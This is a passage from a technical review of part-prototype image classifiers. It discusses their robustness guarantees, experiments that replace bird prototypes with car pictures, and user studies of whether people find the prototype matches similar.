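The most direct remedy would be a mathematical limit on the backbone. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype. With such a classifier, a small enough move in the latent space is guaranteed not to change the label. If an image's vector lies 0.4 from the nearest correct prototype and 0.8 from the nearest wrong one, it can safely move by up to half the difference, 0.2.

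This guarantee applies to pixels only if we also know how much the backbone can stretch a small change. If the backbone never makes the distance between two images more than L times larger, and an image's vector can safely move by ε, then the image itself can safely change by ε/L. With ε at 0.2 and L at 2, the safe change is 0.1. An ordinary backbone has no useful known limit, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents provable guarantees for a shallow version of its prototype network.

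By the same reasoning, ProtoPNet would need a strict limit to rule out the stomach experiment. Suppose a stomach patch starts at a distance of 1 from a head prototype, which gives a similarity score of 0.7. To reach a score of 4, its vector must come within about 0.14 of the prototype, so it has to move by at least 0.86. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by a tiny amount, 8/255, moves the photograph by a total distance of about 12. To guarantee that no such noise could succeed, the backbone would have to shrink every difference between images at least fourteenfold.

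The drawback of a strict limit is that it also pulls the vectors of different classes together. In the extreme case, L is zero and every image has the same vector, so noise cannot move it, but the network cannot tell classes apart. Khan and colleagues therefore encourage a low limit without enforcing one. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the image's vector moves too far.

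The penalty helped a great deal on handwritten digits. With noise of up to 0.20 per pixel, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The network exceeded the intended limit for 95% of the noisy pairs, and one of the three attacks needed no more noise than before to change a label. On Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet categories), the penalty lowered the prototype classifier's normal accuracy from 76.4% to 67.2%.

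Khan and colleagues conclude that robustness on the two photograph collections is still too low for true interpretability, since a person would probably not change their answer even at the highest noise level tested. Their classifiers compare whole images with one prototype per class, and the tests measure only whether the label stays the same. The stomach experiment showed that the label can stay the same while the match moves to a different part of the bird.

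## Tests that replace the prototypes with unrelated pictures

The noise and compression experiments changed the photographs that a network classifies, but Baniecki and Biecek kept the bird photographs and replaced the prototypes with pictures of car parts. If the prototypes' pictures explain the decisions, a network that compares birds with headlights and car doors should classify them badly. In the best case, the network lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

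### Classifying birds by their similarity to cars

Baniecki and Biecek tested ProtoViT, a part-prototype network whose backbone is a vision transformer. The transformer cuts an image into small squares and computes a feature vector for each. Each prototype consists of up to four such vectors. Its similarity score is the sum of their cosine similarities to the vectors of the matching squares in the new image, so the maximum is 4.

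Projection normally replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a bird photograph. Baniecki and Biecek took networks trained on CUB-200-2011 and replaced every prototype with the most similar part they found in 8,144 photographs of cars. Accuracy fell as they replaced a larger share of the prototypes, so they fine-tuned the final layer to correct for the change. They repeated the test with 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that they had not found in CUB-200-2011, such as bald eagles and king penguins.

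They also tried a simpler method, training as usual but using the new pictures in the projection step. ProtoViT requires each prototype to come from a picture of its own species, so they assigned the car pictures to bird species at random. The table shows the average accuracy on bird photographs over five runs.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Cars, substituted after training | Cars, used in training | Unseen birds, substituted after training | Unseen birds, used in training |
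|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 79.7% | 77.6% |

Replacing the prototypes with pictures of cars worked almost as well as replacing them with pictures of unseen birds. The birds were at most 1.9 points better, and for CaiT-XXS-24 the two were practically equal. The comparison slightly favors the cars, because there were four times as many car photographs to search, which made a close match more likely.

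The method of choosing the car parts mattered much more. Substitution after training was 9 points better on average than using the cars in training. The simpler training method assigned about 41 cars to each species, so each prototype had far fewer candidates than under substitution, which could choose from all 8,144 cars. The substituted networks also received extra fine-tuning, which may explain some of the gain.

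### Eyes and headlights

Some of the new matches look almost reasonable. In the DeiT-Small network, the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, scored 3.23 out of 4 against a car's headlight. If the prototype used all four vectors, that is an average cosine similarity of about 0.81. The blue plumage of a lazuli bunting matched blue paint, and black wings matched black car doors. Other matches make little sense, such as those for the Bohemian waxwing, where the car parts did not resemble the bird parts and it was doubtful whether the bird parts resembled one another.

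Baniecki and Biecek warn that their own descriptions of these matches are "only a biased approximation of what the model has actually learned". An eye and a headlight are both round and shiny, but the pair of pictures doesn't show that either property raised the score. With 2,000 prototypes and thousands of cars, some pairs would look sensible by chance. Prototype ambiguity calls for the same caution with ordinary prototypes, but viewers have less reason to notice that they are guessing when a black wing is matched to another black wing.

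### Why the network could still recognise the birds

The matches may depend on real but narrow features, such as colour. A blue car door could then largely replace a blue wing as a prototype. Searching more cars helps, which fits this explanation because a larger collection is more likely to contain the right shade. But it would also help if the matches depended on a shared feature that people can't see.

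Another possibility is that the final layer can classify birds from their similarity to almost any set of vectors, as long as the vectors point in enough different directions. Enough similarity scores can determine a feature vector, just as the distances to several landmarks can determine a hiker's position, whatever the landmarks are.

For example, suppose an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the two reference vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so the cosine similarities are the dot products, 0.6 and 0.96. The first score is the image's first number. If y is the second number, the second score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6y = 0.96, so y = 0.8. The two scores therefore determine the whole vector, even though the references have nothing to do with the image. A final layer trained on such scores can learn to undo the comparison and use the backbone's features almost directly.

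In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for a related type of network. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predicts the label from those scores. If the backbone's vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random vectors are generally enough to recover them exactly. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors. Models with meaningful concepts did marginally better than models with the same number of random vectors.

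Other researchers have found similar effects. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a network could classify images from randomly generated concepts. The network did better with more concepts, and with graded scores rather than yes-or-no answers, which carry less information. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) deliberately uses the landmark idea, describing each item by its cosine similarities to a set of examples, which can come from an unrelated domain.

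The proof does not directly apply to ProtoViT. Each prototype's score comes from the part of the bird that matches it best, so different scores can come from different vectors, and the final layer can't simply recover one vector from the scores. But with 2,000 prototypes and vectors of a few hundred numbers, the scores may still contain enough information to identify the species.

### The control that would separate the two explanations

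Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could do this in the same trained ProtoViT, keeping its backbone fixed and fine-tuning the final layer exactly as before. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the final layer would work without any resemblance between birds and cars, but if it collapsed, the choice of car parts must matter. A second version should use randomly picked car parts, because real image parts may occupy a small region of the latent space that random vectors would miss.

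No one appears to have published this test for ProtoViT or any other part-prototype network trained on photographs. The closest experiment is the one that trained networks with pictures of cars as prototypes. Even with cars assigned to species at random, these networks recognised 69% to 77% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. This suggests that the final layer can work with quite poor prototypes. But the prototypes weren't random, because projection still chose the best match among the cars available for each species.

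Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, ran this type of control on a system that recognises whole objects. The system scans each object and stores 45 numbers that describe its three-dimensional shape. A small trained network converts the features from a fixed backbone into another 45 numbers, and the system picks the object whose stored numbers are most similar. The researchers replaced the real shape descriptions with those of randomly generated shapes, or shuffled the real ones among the objects, and retrained the small network each time.

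| Objects | Real descriptions | Random descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial parts without texture | 56.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Household objects | 45.9% | 42.9% | 43.1% |
| Gears, nuts and screws | 90.4% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Only the difference for household objects was clearly larger than expected by chance, and it did not appear with a second backbone. A network could therefore learn to match a photograph of a screw to the shape description of a gear almost as well as to the correct description.

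Accuracy fell sharply when no trained step could adapt. Tao and colleagues also compared each photograph's features directly with the average features of each object. When they shuffled those averages, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 1.3% on the industrial parts and from 80.3% to 1.0% on the gears, nuts and screws. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar contrast with artificial images of coloured shapes. A model with badly learned concepts classified every image correctly with a trained final layer, but only 21% with a fixed rule that assumed each concept matched its name.

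For ProtoViT, the accuracy before fine-tuning is as informative as the accuracy afterwards. Before fine-tuning, a car part has the same weights as the bird part it replaced, so it has to play the same role in classification. Fine-tuning the final layer may change that role.

If random vectors failed, researchers would still need to find out what the birds and cars have in common. They could turn the car photographs grey or shift their hues before the search. A large drop in accuracy for the lazuli bunting and other colourful species would then be good evidence that the network had matched the birds to the cars by colour.

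### A zero that counts against zero

A prototype's picture can also suggest the wrong role in the decision. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, studied this with handwritten digits. Their prototypes represent whole digits, and a decoder network turns the prototype vectors back into images. In the main experiment, the network had to distinguish zeros from all other digits. It had four layers of prototypes and classified 99.48% of the test images correctly. Two of the four prototypes in the last layer looked like shapeless clouds.

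García-Cuesta and colleagues then copied the four prototypes into a simpler, one-layer network, kept them fixed and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy rose to 99.83%. One prototype now looked like a clear zero, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, which the network classified correctly. Yet the final layer associated this prototype with "others" at 66% and with "zero" at 34%.

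These percentages are rescaled weights from the final layer, so 66% is not the probability that the network takes the picture for another digit. The final layer multiplies each weight by an image's squared distance from the prototype. The 66% and 34% imply that each additional unit of squared distance raises the total for "zero" by about 0.66 points relative to "others". Moving away from the zero-like prototype therefore favours "zero", the opposite of what a viewer would expect.

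When an image lies almost exactly on the prototype, the distance is close to zero, so the prototype contributes almost nothing, whatever its weight. The other three prototypes must therefore have decided the labels of the twelve nearest zeros. García-Cuesta and colleagues call the zero-like prototype the decisive signal for "others", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They did show that a viewer can't infer the direction of a prototype's influence from its picture.

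They report that this example is typical of their results. They also mention a prototype in the ten-digit task that looked like an 8 or a 9 but was associated with 0. ProtoPNet is less prone to this mistake, because a close match normally adds points for the prototype's own species. But Baniecki and Biecek found a related problem in the ProtoViT with car prototypes, where similar prototypes had contradictory weights for the pine grosbeak.

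In the digit study's ten-digit task, García-Cuesta and colleagues also fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the encoder, the decoder and the final layer around them. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoder produced sharp digits. This shows that training the rest of the network around an arbitrary vector can produce a convincing picture. It doesn't settle the question about the cars, because the encoder could move the images' vectors towards the random prototypes, whereas the bird test needs a fixed backbone.

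### Does the picture carry the prototype's meaning?

If colour explains the car results, a picture of a black car door shows the right colour but is otherwise misleading. The original picture of a black wing might be just as incomplete, but it would not look out of place.

The picture is even less useful if the final layer can work with almost any reference vectors. A single match would then mean nothing by itself, just as the distance to one landmark doesn't give a hiker's position. The information would be in the pattern of all the scores and the weights that combine them, which a display of the few strongest matches can't show.

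The substitution may be weak evidence about the original network. The backbone learned to recognise birds with bird prototypes in place, and it kept what it had learned when the pictures changed. The original prototypes may well have responded to beaks and wing bars, and the cars may simply be bad illustrations of good detectors. The experiment can't rule this out, but in that case the meaning lies in the backbone and the vector, and someone has to check separately whether the picture illustrates them well.

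High accuracy does not show that a network's prototypes match the pictures used to represent them. *ProtoSolo* (2025) introduces a network that bases each decision on a single prototype, and reports that both this network and ProtoPNet became more accurate without projection. Concept names can be equally uninformative. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives examples in which a concept bottleneck model still identified the bird after all its concept names were replaced with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The concepts had been assigned to species in advance, so they could reveal the species regardless of their names.

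Baniecki and Biecek expect their result to hold for pictures other than cars, but they tested substitution only on ProtoViT. Substitution would not work on PIP-Net, which has no projection step. However, they showed that an attacker who can influence PIP-Net's training can make it mislabel medical images while its displayed explanation hides the cause.

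## Studies that ask people to judge the matches

Baniecki and Biecek, Nauta and colleagues, and Hoffmann and colleagues relied mainly on their own impressions when they called a match strange. A few other researchers have shown matches to outside participants and asked them to rate the matches, choose between them or answer yes-or-no questions. Only one of the studies below compared the answers with the network's similarity scores.

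### Ratings by crowd workers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of visual explanation on people, including those of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each study had 50 participants, five for each of ten sets of bird photographs. They compared each prototype with the matched patch and rated the two as not similar (1), somewhat not similar (2), somewhat similar (3) or similar (4).

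Participants judged the matches as part of two larger tasks. In the agreement task, they saw the matches for one predicted species and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the ProtoPNet version of the distinction task, they saw the matches for four species and picked the species they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and replaced the species' names with numbers, so participants had to rely on the pictures.

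For ProtoTree, the correlation between the ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. The scale of ProtoPNet's scores varies between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the matches. It was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). They concluded that the networks' similarity differs from people's.

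The negative numbers probably mean that people tended to agree with ProtoPNet, not that they preferred the matches it scored lowest. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports "no significant negative correlation" as evidence of a gap, which makes sense only if agreement would have produced a negative number. It would if the network's best match has rank 1 and its worst has rank 10, because when people rate the best match highest, the ratings fall as the rank numbers rise. On this reading, the two results show weak and moderate agreement.

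The p-values also indicate how many data points went into each correlation. For a correlation r and n points, the usual test statistic is

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

A correlation of r = −0.52 across ten points gives t = −1.72 and the reported p-value of 0.12. Ten points also give the p-value of 0.49 for the other task. ProtoPNet starts with ten prototypes per species, so each point is probably the average rating for one rank.

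Ten points are too few to show much. A rank correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and almost 0.9 at the 0.1% level that Kim and colleagues chose. If the true correlation were −0.5, the test would miss it about 70% of the time even at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around −0.52 runs from roughly −0.87 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with anything from close agreement to no agreement.

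Averaging creates the opposite problem because it cancels out differences between participants and between birds. The averages for ten ranks could follow the network's ranking closely even if people's judgments of individual matches often did not. The order of the pictures may have mattered too. Kim and colleagues write that they shuffled the matches, but participants in the agreement task saw a screen saying that the matches ran from high similarity to low. If they did, participants had a hint about the network's ranking, which could help explain the stronger correlation in that task.

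### The narrow range of ProtoTree's scores

ProtoTree's correlation of 0.06 has a different weakness. In an example from *HIVE*, reproduced in *This looks like what?*, all the scores lie between 0.960 and 0.993. A narrow range of scores is enough to lower a correlation. For example, height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults between 175 and 177 centimetres tall.

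If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrow range is

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range and u is the fraction of the original spread that remains. If r is 0.5 and the scores keep only a tenth of their spread, r′ is 0.06. We would therefore expect the published figure if people and ProtoTree agreed moderately well overall but the participants saw only matches with nearly identical scores. One example can't establish that all the scores were this close, but it makes the low correlation hard to interpret.

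Participants gave ProtoTree's matches an average rating of 2.4 when they thought the predicted species was correct and 2.0 when they thought it was wrong, both below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. If the network's similarity scores were generally above 0.96, people gave low ratings to matches that the network scored as almost perfect, and the narrow range of scores can't explain that.

ProtoPNet did better. Its matches averaged 2.9 for the species that participants judged correct and 2.0 or 2.1 for those they judged incorrect. The 2.9 overstates how similar the network's matches looked, because participants tended to choose the species whose prototypes they found most similar. Still, the difference shows that they weren't rating at random.

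In the distinction task, participants also agreed to some extent with ProtoPNet about which species a bird resembled. The network had classified every photograph correctly, and participants chose the same species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They saw no scores or names, so they must have relied largely on the likeness between the patches. The study could not show, however, that they ranked the individual matches as the network did.

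### Choosing between two matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, ran a larger study without rating scales. They trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. Their baseline, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups the segments by their feature vectors. ACE doesn't match prototypes to new images, so they showed participants two segments from the same group instead.

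Participants saw two matches from different methods side by side and chose the one whose marked regions were more alike. They could also answer "both" or "none". Davoodi and colleagues counted a match as accepted if a participant chose it or answered "both". In a separate experiment with the same layout, participants judged single prototypes by whether the marked patch contained relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else. The last column of the table comes from a third experiment, in which participants guessed the network's answer.

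| Method | Matches accepted | Prototypes accepted on their own | Network's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 42.98% | 95.18% | 92.86% |
| ProtoPNet | 40.41% | 65.50% | 96.01% |
| SPARROW | 36.74% | 51.79% | 85.40% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.03% | 60.26% | 89.92% |
| ProtoTree | 34.97% | 89.56% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 31.71% | 61.11% | 48.77% |
| ACE | 30.56% | 53.25% | not tested |

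People accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. The gap was even larger for ProtoTree. A prototype can clearly show a bird's head and still match something that doesn't look like it, so clear prototypes are poor evidence that the matches will make sense.

The matches came from 1,984 comparisons, so each method appeared in about 570. If the answers were independent, each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points. TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over ProtoPool is probably real. ProtoPool's matches scored barely higher than pairs of segments that ACE had merely put in the same group.

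The acceptance rates may be too low, because participants were told to choose the closer of the two matches. Someone who found both fairly similar might have chosen only the better one. But this can't explain all the rejections. The published acceptance rates average about 36% across the seven methods, or 0.72 accepted matches per comparison. An answer of "both" adds two accepted matches, a single choice adds one and "none" adds nothing, so participants must have answered "none" in at least 28% of the comparisons. They therefore rejected more than a quarter of the matches outright, even if they found every match they passed over for a better one acceptable.

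The other match shown on the screen seems to have affected the answers too. Participants accepted 53% of TesNet's matches when the other match came from ProtoTree, but only 31% when it came from SPARROW. Some of this difference is chance, since each pairing had only about a hundred comparisons, but it is consistent with Tversky's finding that similarity judgments depend on the other options.

Davoodi and colleagues also ran a simpler version without the options "both" and "none". In 1,156 comparisons, people preferred TesNet's match 71.88% of the time, ProtoPNet's 64.47% and ProtoTree's 51.93%. The newer networks in the study were meant to improve on ProtoPNet, but only TesNet had matches that people liked better. *HIVE*, which used a quite different study design, also found higher ratings for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

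While preparing the experiments, Davoodi and colleagues noticed one possible reason for poor matches. A TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per group of animals, classified about 88% of the images correctly, yet the matched patches looked very unlike the prototypes. For a correct classification, an image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six. A photograph of a fox at a distance of 5 from the fox prototype and at least 6 from the others would be classified correctly, even though the fox prototype is not a close match.

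### Following the count without seeing the likeness

People accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches, but they guessed its answer 96% of the time. These results are compatible because the third experiment gave participants much more information than the pictures alone. For each photograph, they saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes in order, each with a code number for its species and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the best match and proportionally lower for the rest.

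For example, species 31 might have five of the ten matches, with confidences of 100%, 96%, 90%, 84% and 80%, while no other species has more than two. Participants could easily tell that the answer is species 31 without looking at any of the birds. The instructions also explained that the network's choice depends on how similar the prototypes are and how often a species appears.

ProtoPool's result fits this explanation. Its prototypes can belong to several species, so the researchers listed the three most strongly associated species for each one. This made the count ambiguous, and participants guessed only 48.77% of the answers correctly. Kim and colleagues' distinction task is also a useful comparison because it showed ProtoPNet's matches without scores. Participants identified the species only 54.5% of the time, although they had just four to choose from. The two studies used different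 networks and photographs, so the scores may not account for the whole difference.

The 96% also applies only to the photographs Davoodi and colleagues kept, those for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, these were only 12% of the bird photographs. The selection makes sense for testing whether people can follow a short explanation, but it leaves out the network's other decisions.

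The experiment does show that people understand ProtoPNet's final step. They can combine the scores to reach the network's conclusion, which is a form of simulatability. But the network had already calculated those scores. Someone who saw only a new photograph and the stored prototypes would have to predict the scores first. Repeating the experiment with the pictures hidden would show how much the pictures contributed. If participants still guessed about 96% of the answers correctly, the pictures would have added almost nothing.

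### How good are the two designs?

Davoodi and colleagues criticize *HIVE* for covering only two part-prototype networks and one dataset. They say its four-point scale may be unreliable because people can disagree about what "somewhat similar" means. They also object that it assumed participants would understand each prototype, although some show only background, and that it judged answers by the correct species without checking that participants could tell birds apart. Their last criticism is that it marked patches with rectangles that often covered more than the area that produced the score.

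They also object that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, unlike the networks' own calculation. This criticism is fair for a test of the whole decision, but hiding the scores was right for ratings of similarity, because people who know that the network scored a match at 98% may be more inclined to see a likeness.

Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with an outline around the area where the prototype's heatmap exceeded 70%. The outline is more precise, but Gautam and colleagues showed that such heatmaps can highlight the wrong pixels. Participants may therefore have rejected some matches because the outline was misplaced, even though the patches the network compared looked alike. The same problem affects the ratings in *HIVE*. A study could test whether misplaced highlighting changes people's judgments by showing each match twice, once with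 the usual heatmap and once with a PRP map, which traces the score back to the pixels.

Another weakness is that the instructions didn't separate whether two patches show the same part from whether they look alike. Participants had to say which regions were "conceptually closer". The instructions gave a cat's face and paws as an example of a bad match and described a good one as visually and conceptually very similar. Given a yellow bird's head and a black bird's head, one participant might accept the match because both are heads, and another might reject it because they look different. Both would be following the instructions, so the acceptance rate combines the two judgements. The two could conflict in the catbird example, where the colours differ but the speckles match.

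Participants also had to get a perfect score on a qualification test, and the researchers checked their later work with more test items. This screening removes careless workers, but it could also remove careful ones whose idea of similarity differed from the researchers'. The remaining participants may therefore agree with the researchers more than most people would.

A more basic limit is that Davoodi and colleagues showed participants only the most important prototype matches for each photograph. This is reasonable, because a user would see those first, and the low acceptance rates are good evidence against the first half of the two-way condition, that patches with a high score look alike. But because participants never saw pairs with low scores, the study can't show whether patches that look alike receive high scores, or whether people's acceptance rises with the score.

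To answer these questions, researchers would have to show people pairs from the whole range of scores, including some that look alike but score low. They would also need to measure how well the participants agree with one another, because that agreement limits how well any network can predict their ratings. If two people's ratings of the same matches correlate at only 0.3, even a perfect measure of average human opinion would correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.3, so a correlation of 0.4 between a network's scores and one person's ratings would be quite good.

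### Judging prototypes without a match

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, showed 15 people single prototypes from ten classes of everyday photographs, each with the name of its class, and asked whether the prototype was useful for recognising that class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were "totally useful", which apparently means that every participant called them useful.

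Unanimity is a strict standard, which may explain why these figures seem much worse than the acceptance rates for single prototypes in the later study. If each of 15 people independently had a 92% chance of calling a prototype useful, all 15 would do so only about 29% of the time. The participants didn't rate any matches, but the researchers inspected some themselves and found, for example, that a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

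Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, came closer to asking about matches. They used PIP-Net, which illustrates each prototype with the ten image patches that match it most strongly. If the network's similarity agrees with people's, the ten patches should all seem to show the same thing. The researchers asked 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, whether the patches were inconsistent, for example because some showed a bird's head and others its wing. Participants found the patches inconsistent for 91.7% of the bird prototypes, 86.1% of the car prototypes and 70.6% of the pet prototypes.

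Participants saw only the ten most suspicious prototypes in each dataset, so these percentages do not describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. Michalski and colleagues looked for prototypes whose patches formed separate groups in the latent space, then chose those with the most dissimilar groups. Most PIP-Net prototypes are probably more consistent, since on average 84% of a bird prototype's top patches show the same part of the bird.

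The researchers chose prototypes whose patches had feature vectors that formed separate groups in the network's latent space, and these groups predicted where people would see two different things. Participants also sorted the patches into two concepts, and their sorting agreed with the latent-space groups 92% of the time for birds and 78% for cars. For pets the figure was only 54%, perhaps because some pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. So distances in the latent space can reflect differences that people notice, even when the network assigns all the patches to one prototype. The evidence would be stronger if participants had also judged some prototypes without separate groups, because people who are asked to look for inconsistency may find it anywhere.

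Newer studies have asked people other questions. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 participants to pick the region of a new image that matched a prototype. They succeeded 60% of the time for PIP-Net and 69% for the network that the paper introduces. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate visual similarity from 1 to 5, but they compared the input image with an artificially generated prototype instead of a patch from a training photograph.

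### Ratings by radiologists

Experts may judge a match differently from crowd workers. A radiologist might accept a match between two tumours with different textures because both have an irregular edge, or reject a match that looks good to a layperson because only one tumour has a clinically important detail. For a medical network, this expert judgment matters more than general visual likeness.

The few studies with radiologists are very small. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether ProtoPNet's strongest match for each of a selection of breast images made clinical sense. A high rating would not necessarily mean that the two patches looked alike. The thesis calls this evaluation preliminary. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues consulted two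 radiologists about a ProtoPNet that correctly classified 70% of the lesions in three-dimensional breast scans.

In *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes*, Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about visual similarity. Two radiologists judged, yes or no, whether matched regions of fractured vertebrae looked similar, and they accepted more matches for severe fractures than for moderate ones. Severe fractures reduce a vertebra's height by more than 40%, so the deformity may be easier to recognise in both pictures. The test set contained only 14 severe and 18 moderate fractures, and with two raters it is hard to separate the network's mistakes from one radiologist's personal standards.

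## Networks redesigned to make prototype matches clearer

Several research groups have tried to make prototype matches clearer by changing the networks. Each redesign is based on an assumption about why matches are unclear, so it also tests that assumption. For example, if separating colour from shape makes matches easier to understand, then mixing the two was part of the similarity gap. Most redesigns change several things at once, though, which makes it harder to tell which change helped.

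### Separating colour from shape and texture

ProtoPNet reduces all the differences between two patches to one number, but Pach and colleagues' LucidPPN calculates two, each in a separate branch. One branch receives a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it cannot use hue. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to about 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the feature grid. This branch's six layers process each pixel separately, so it can respond to the colour of a small area but not to an outline or a pattern.

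For every prototype, each branch produces a map with a value between 0 and 1 at each position. The network multiplies the two maps position by position and takes the highest product as the similarity score. A species' score is the average of its prototypes' scores. Pach and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a lazuli bunting and four prototypes of that species.

| Prototype | Shape and texture | Colour | Similarity score |
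|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.86 |

The fourth match is the weakest, and the two factors show that shape or texture lowered the score more than colour did.

The network multiplies the maps before taking the highest value, so shape and colour have to match in the same place to produce a high score. If the shape matches at 0.9 on the head and 0.2 on the wing, and the colour at 0.2 on the head and 0.9 on the wing, both products are 0.18. Multiplying the two highest values would have given 0.81.

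Pach and colleagues tested how much the networks depend on colour. They rotated the hues of the bird photographs by a random angle, then rescaled each pixel to restore its original brightness.

| Network | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, changed hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The greyscale branch could not lose accuracy, because its input stayed the same. LucidPPN's accuracy fell by about a third as many percentage points as PIP-Net's. This doesn't mean that its matches agree better with people's judgments, since a person would also hesitate to call a lazuli bunting with an orange head a match. LucidPPN's advantage is that its display can show why a match became weaker, because the colour score falls and the greyscale score doesn't.

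Adding the colour branch raised accuracy by 1.4 points on birds and 1.7 on flowers, but not on cars, where the same car model comes in many colours. These gains probably understate how useful colour is, because Pach and colleagues trained the greyscale branch to classify as well as possible by itself, which left little for colour to add.

The separation is also incomplete. Both branches receive information about brightness, so the white neck of a pelican could raise both scores. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that the first score still mixes shape, texture and contrast. For a prototype like the green, speckled catbird, LucidPPN could show that colour was unimportant, but not whether the match came from the plumage's texture or its contrast.

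### Did separating colour help people?

In the first user study, Pach and colleagues recruited 60 online workers, 30 for each network. For each of ten photographs, participants saw the prototypes for the two species the network rated most likely, without scores, and guessed which species the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for random guessing.

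The difference is only just significant (p = 0.044) in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in LucidPPN's favour. A two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 point in PIP-Net's favour to 17 in LucidPPN's. Participants also had more information with LucidPPN, which always displayed four prototypes per species, while PIP-Net displayed between one and four, about three on average.

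Colour may not have caused the improvement, because LucidPPN also differs from PIP-Net in how it arranges its prototypes. During training, a separate network divides each bird into parts, and LucidPPN learns to assign the first prototype of every species to one part, the second to another, and so on. A user can then compare the belly of one species with the belly of another.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Pach and colleagues added a third group of 30 workers, who used a network with the same arrangement of parts but a single branch that processed colour photographs. This group did about as well as the LucidPPN group, and Pach and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the arrangement of parts. The single-branch network was also more accurate, classifying 86.6% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 81.5% for LucidPPN. The study therefore gives little reason to think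 that mixing colour with other visual features had made the network's decisions hard to predict.

In a second study, forty workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decisions. Those who saw only the pictures did no better than chance, even though the display included greyscale patches, colour patches and a bar with the typical colours. Those who also saw the two scores did 23% better.

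This is good evidence that prototypes are ambiguous, because even pictures designed to separate colour from everything else did not reveal how much the network used colour. Showing a colour score next to a shape score did work, but the test was then fairly easy, since the two scores almost give the answer. These scores aren't available from ProtoPNet, which never computes them.

### Training on two versions of the same picture

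*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different cause for unclear prototype matches, pointing out that earlier networks encourage all images of a class to share the same prototypes. In the paper's example, a class consists of cartoons that contain a sun or a dog. A network could learn one prototype that responds to both, and would then score a sun and a dog as similar because they predict the same label.

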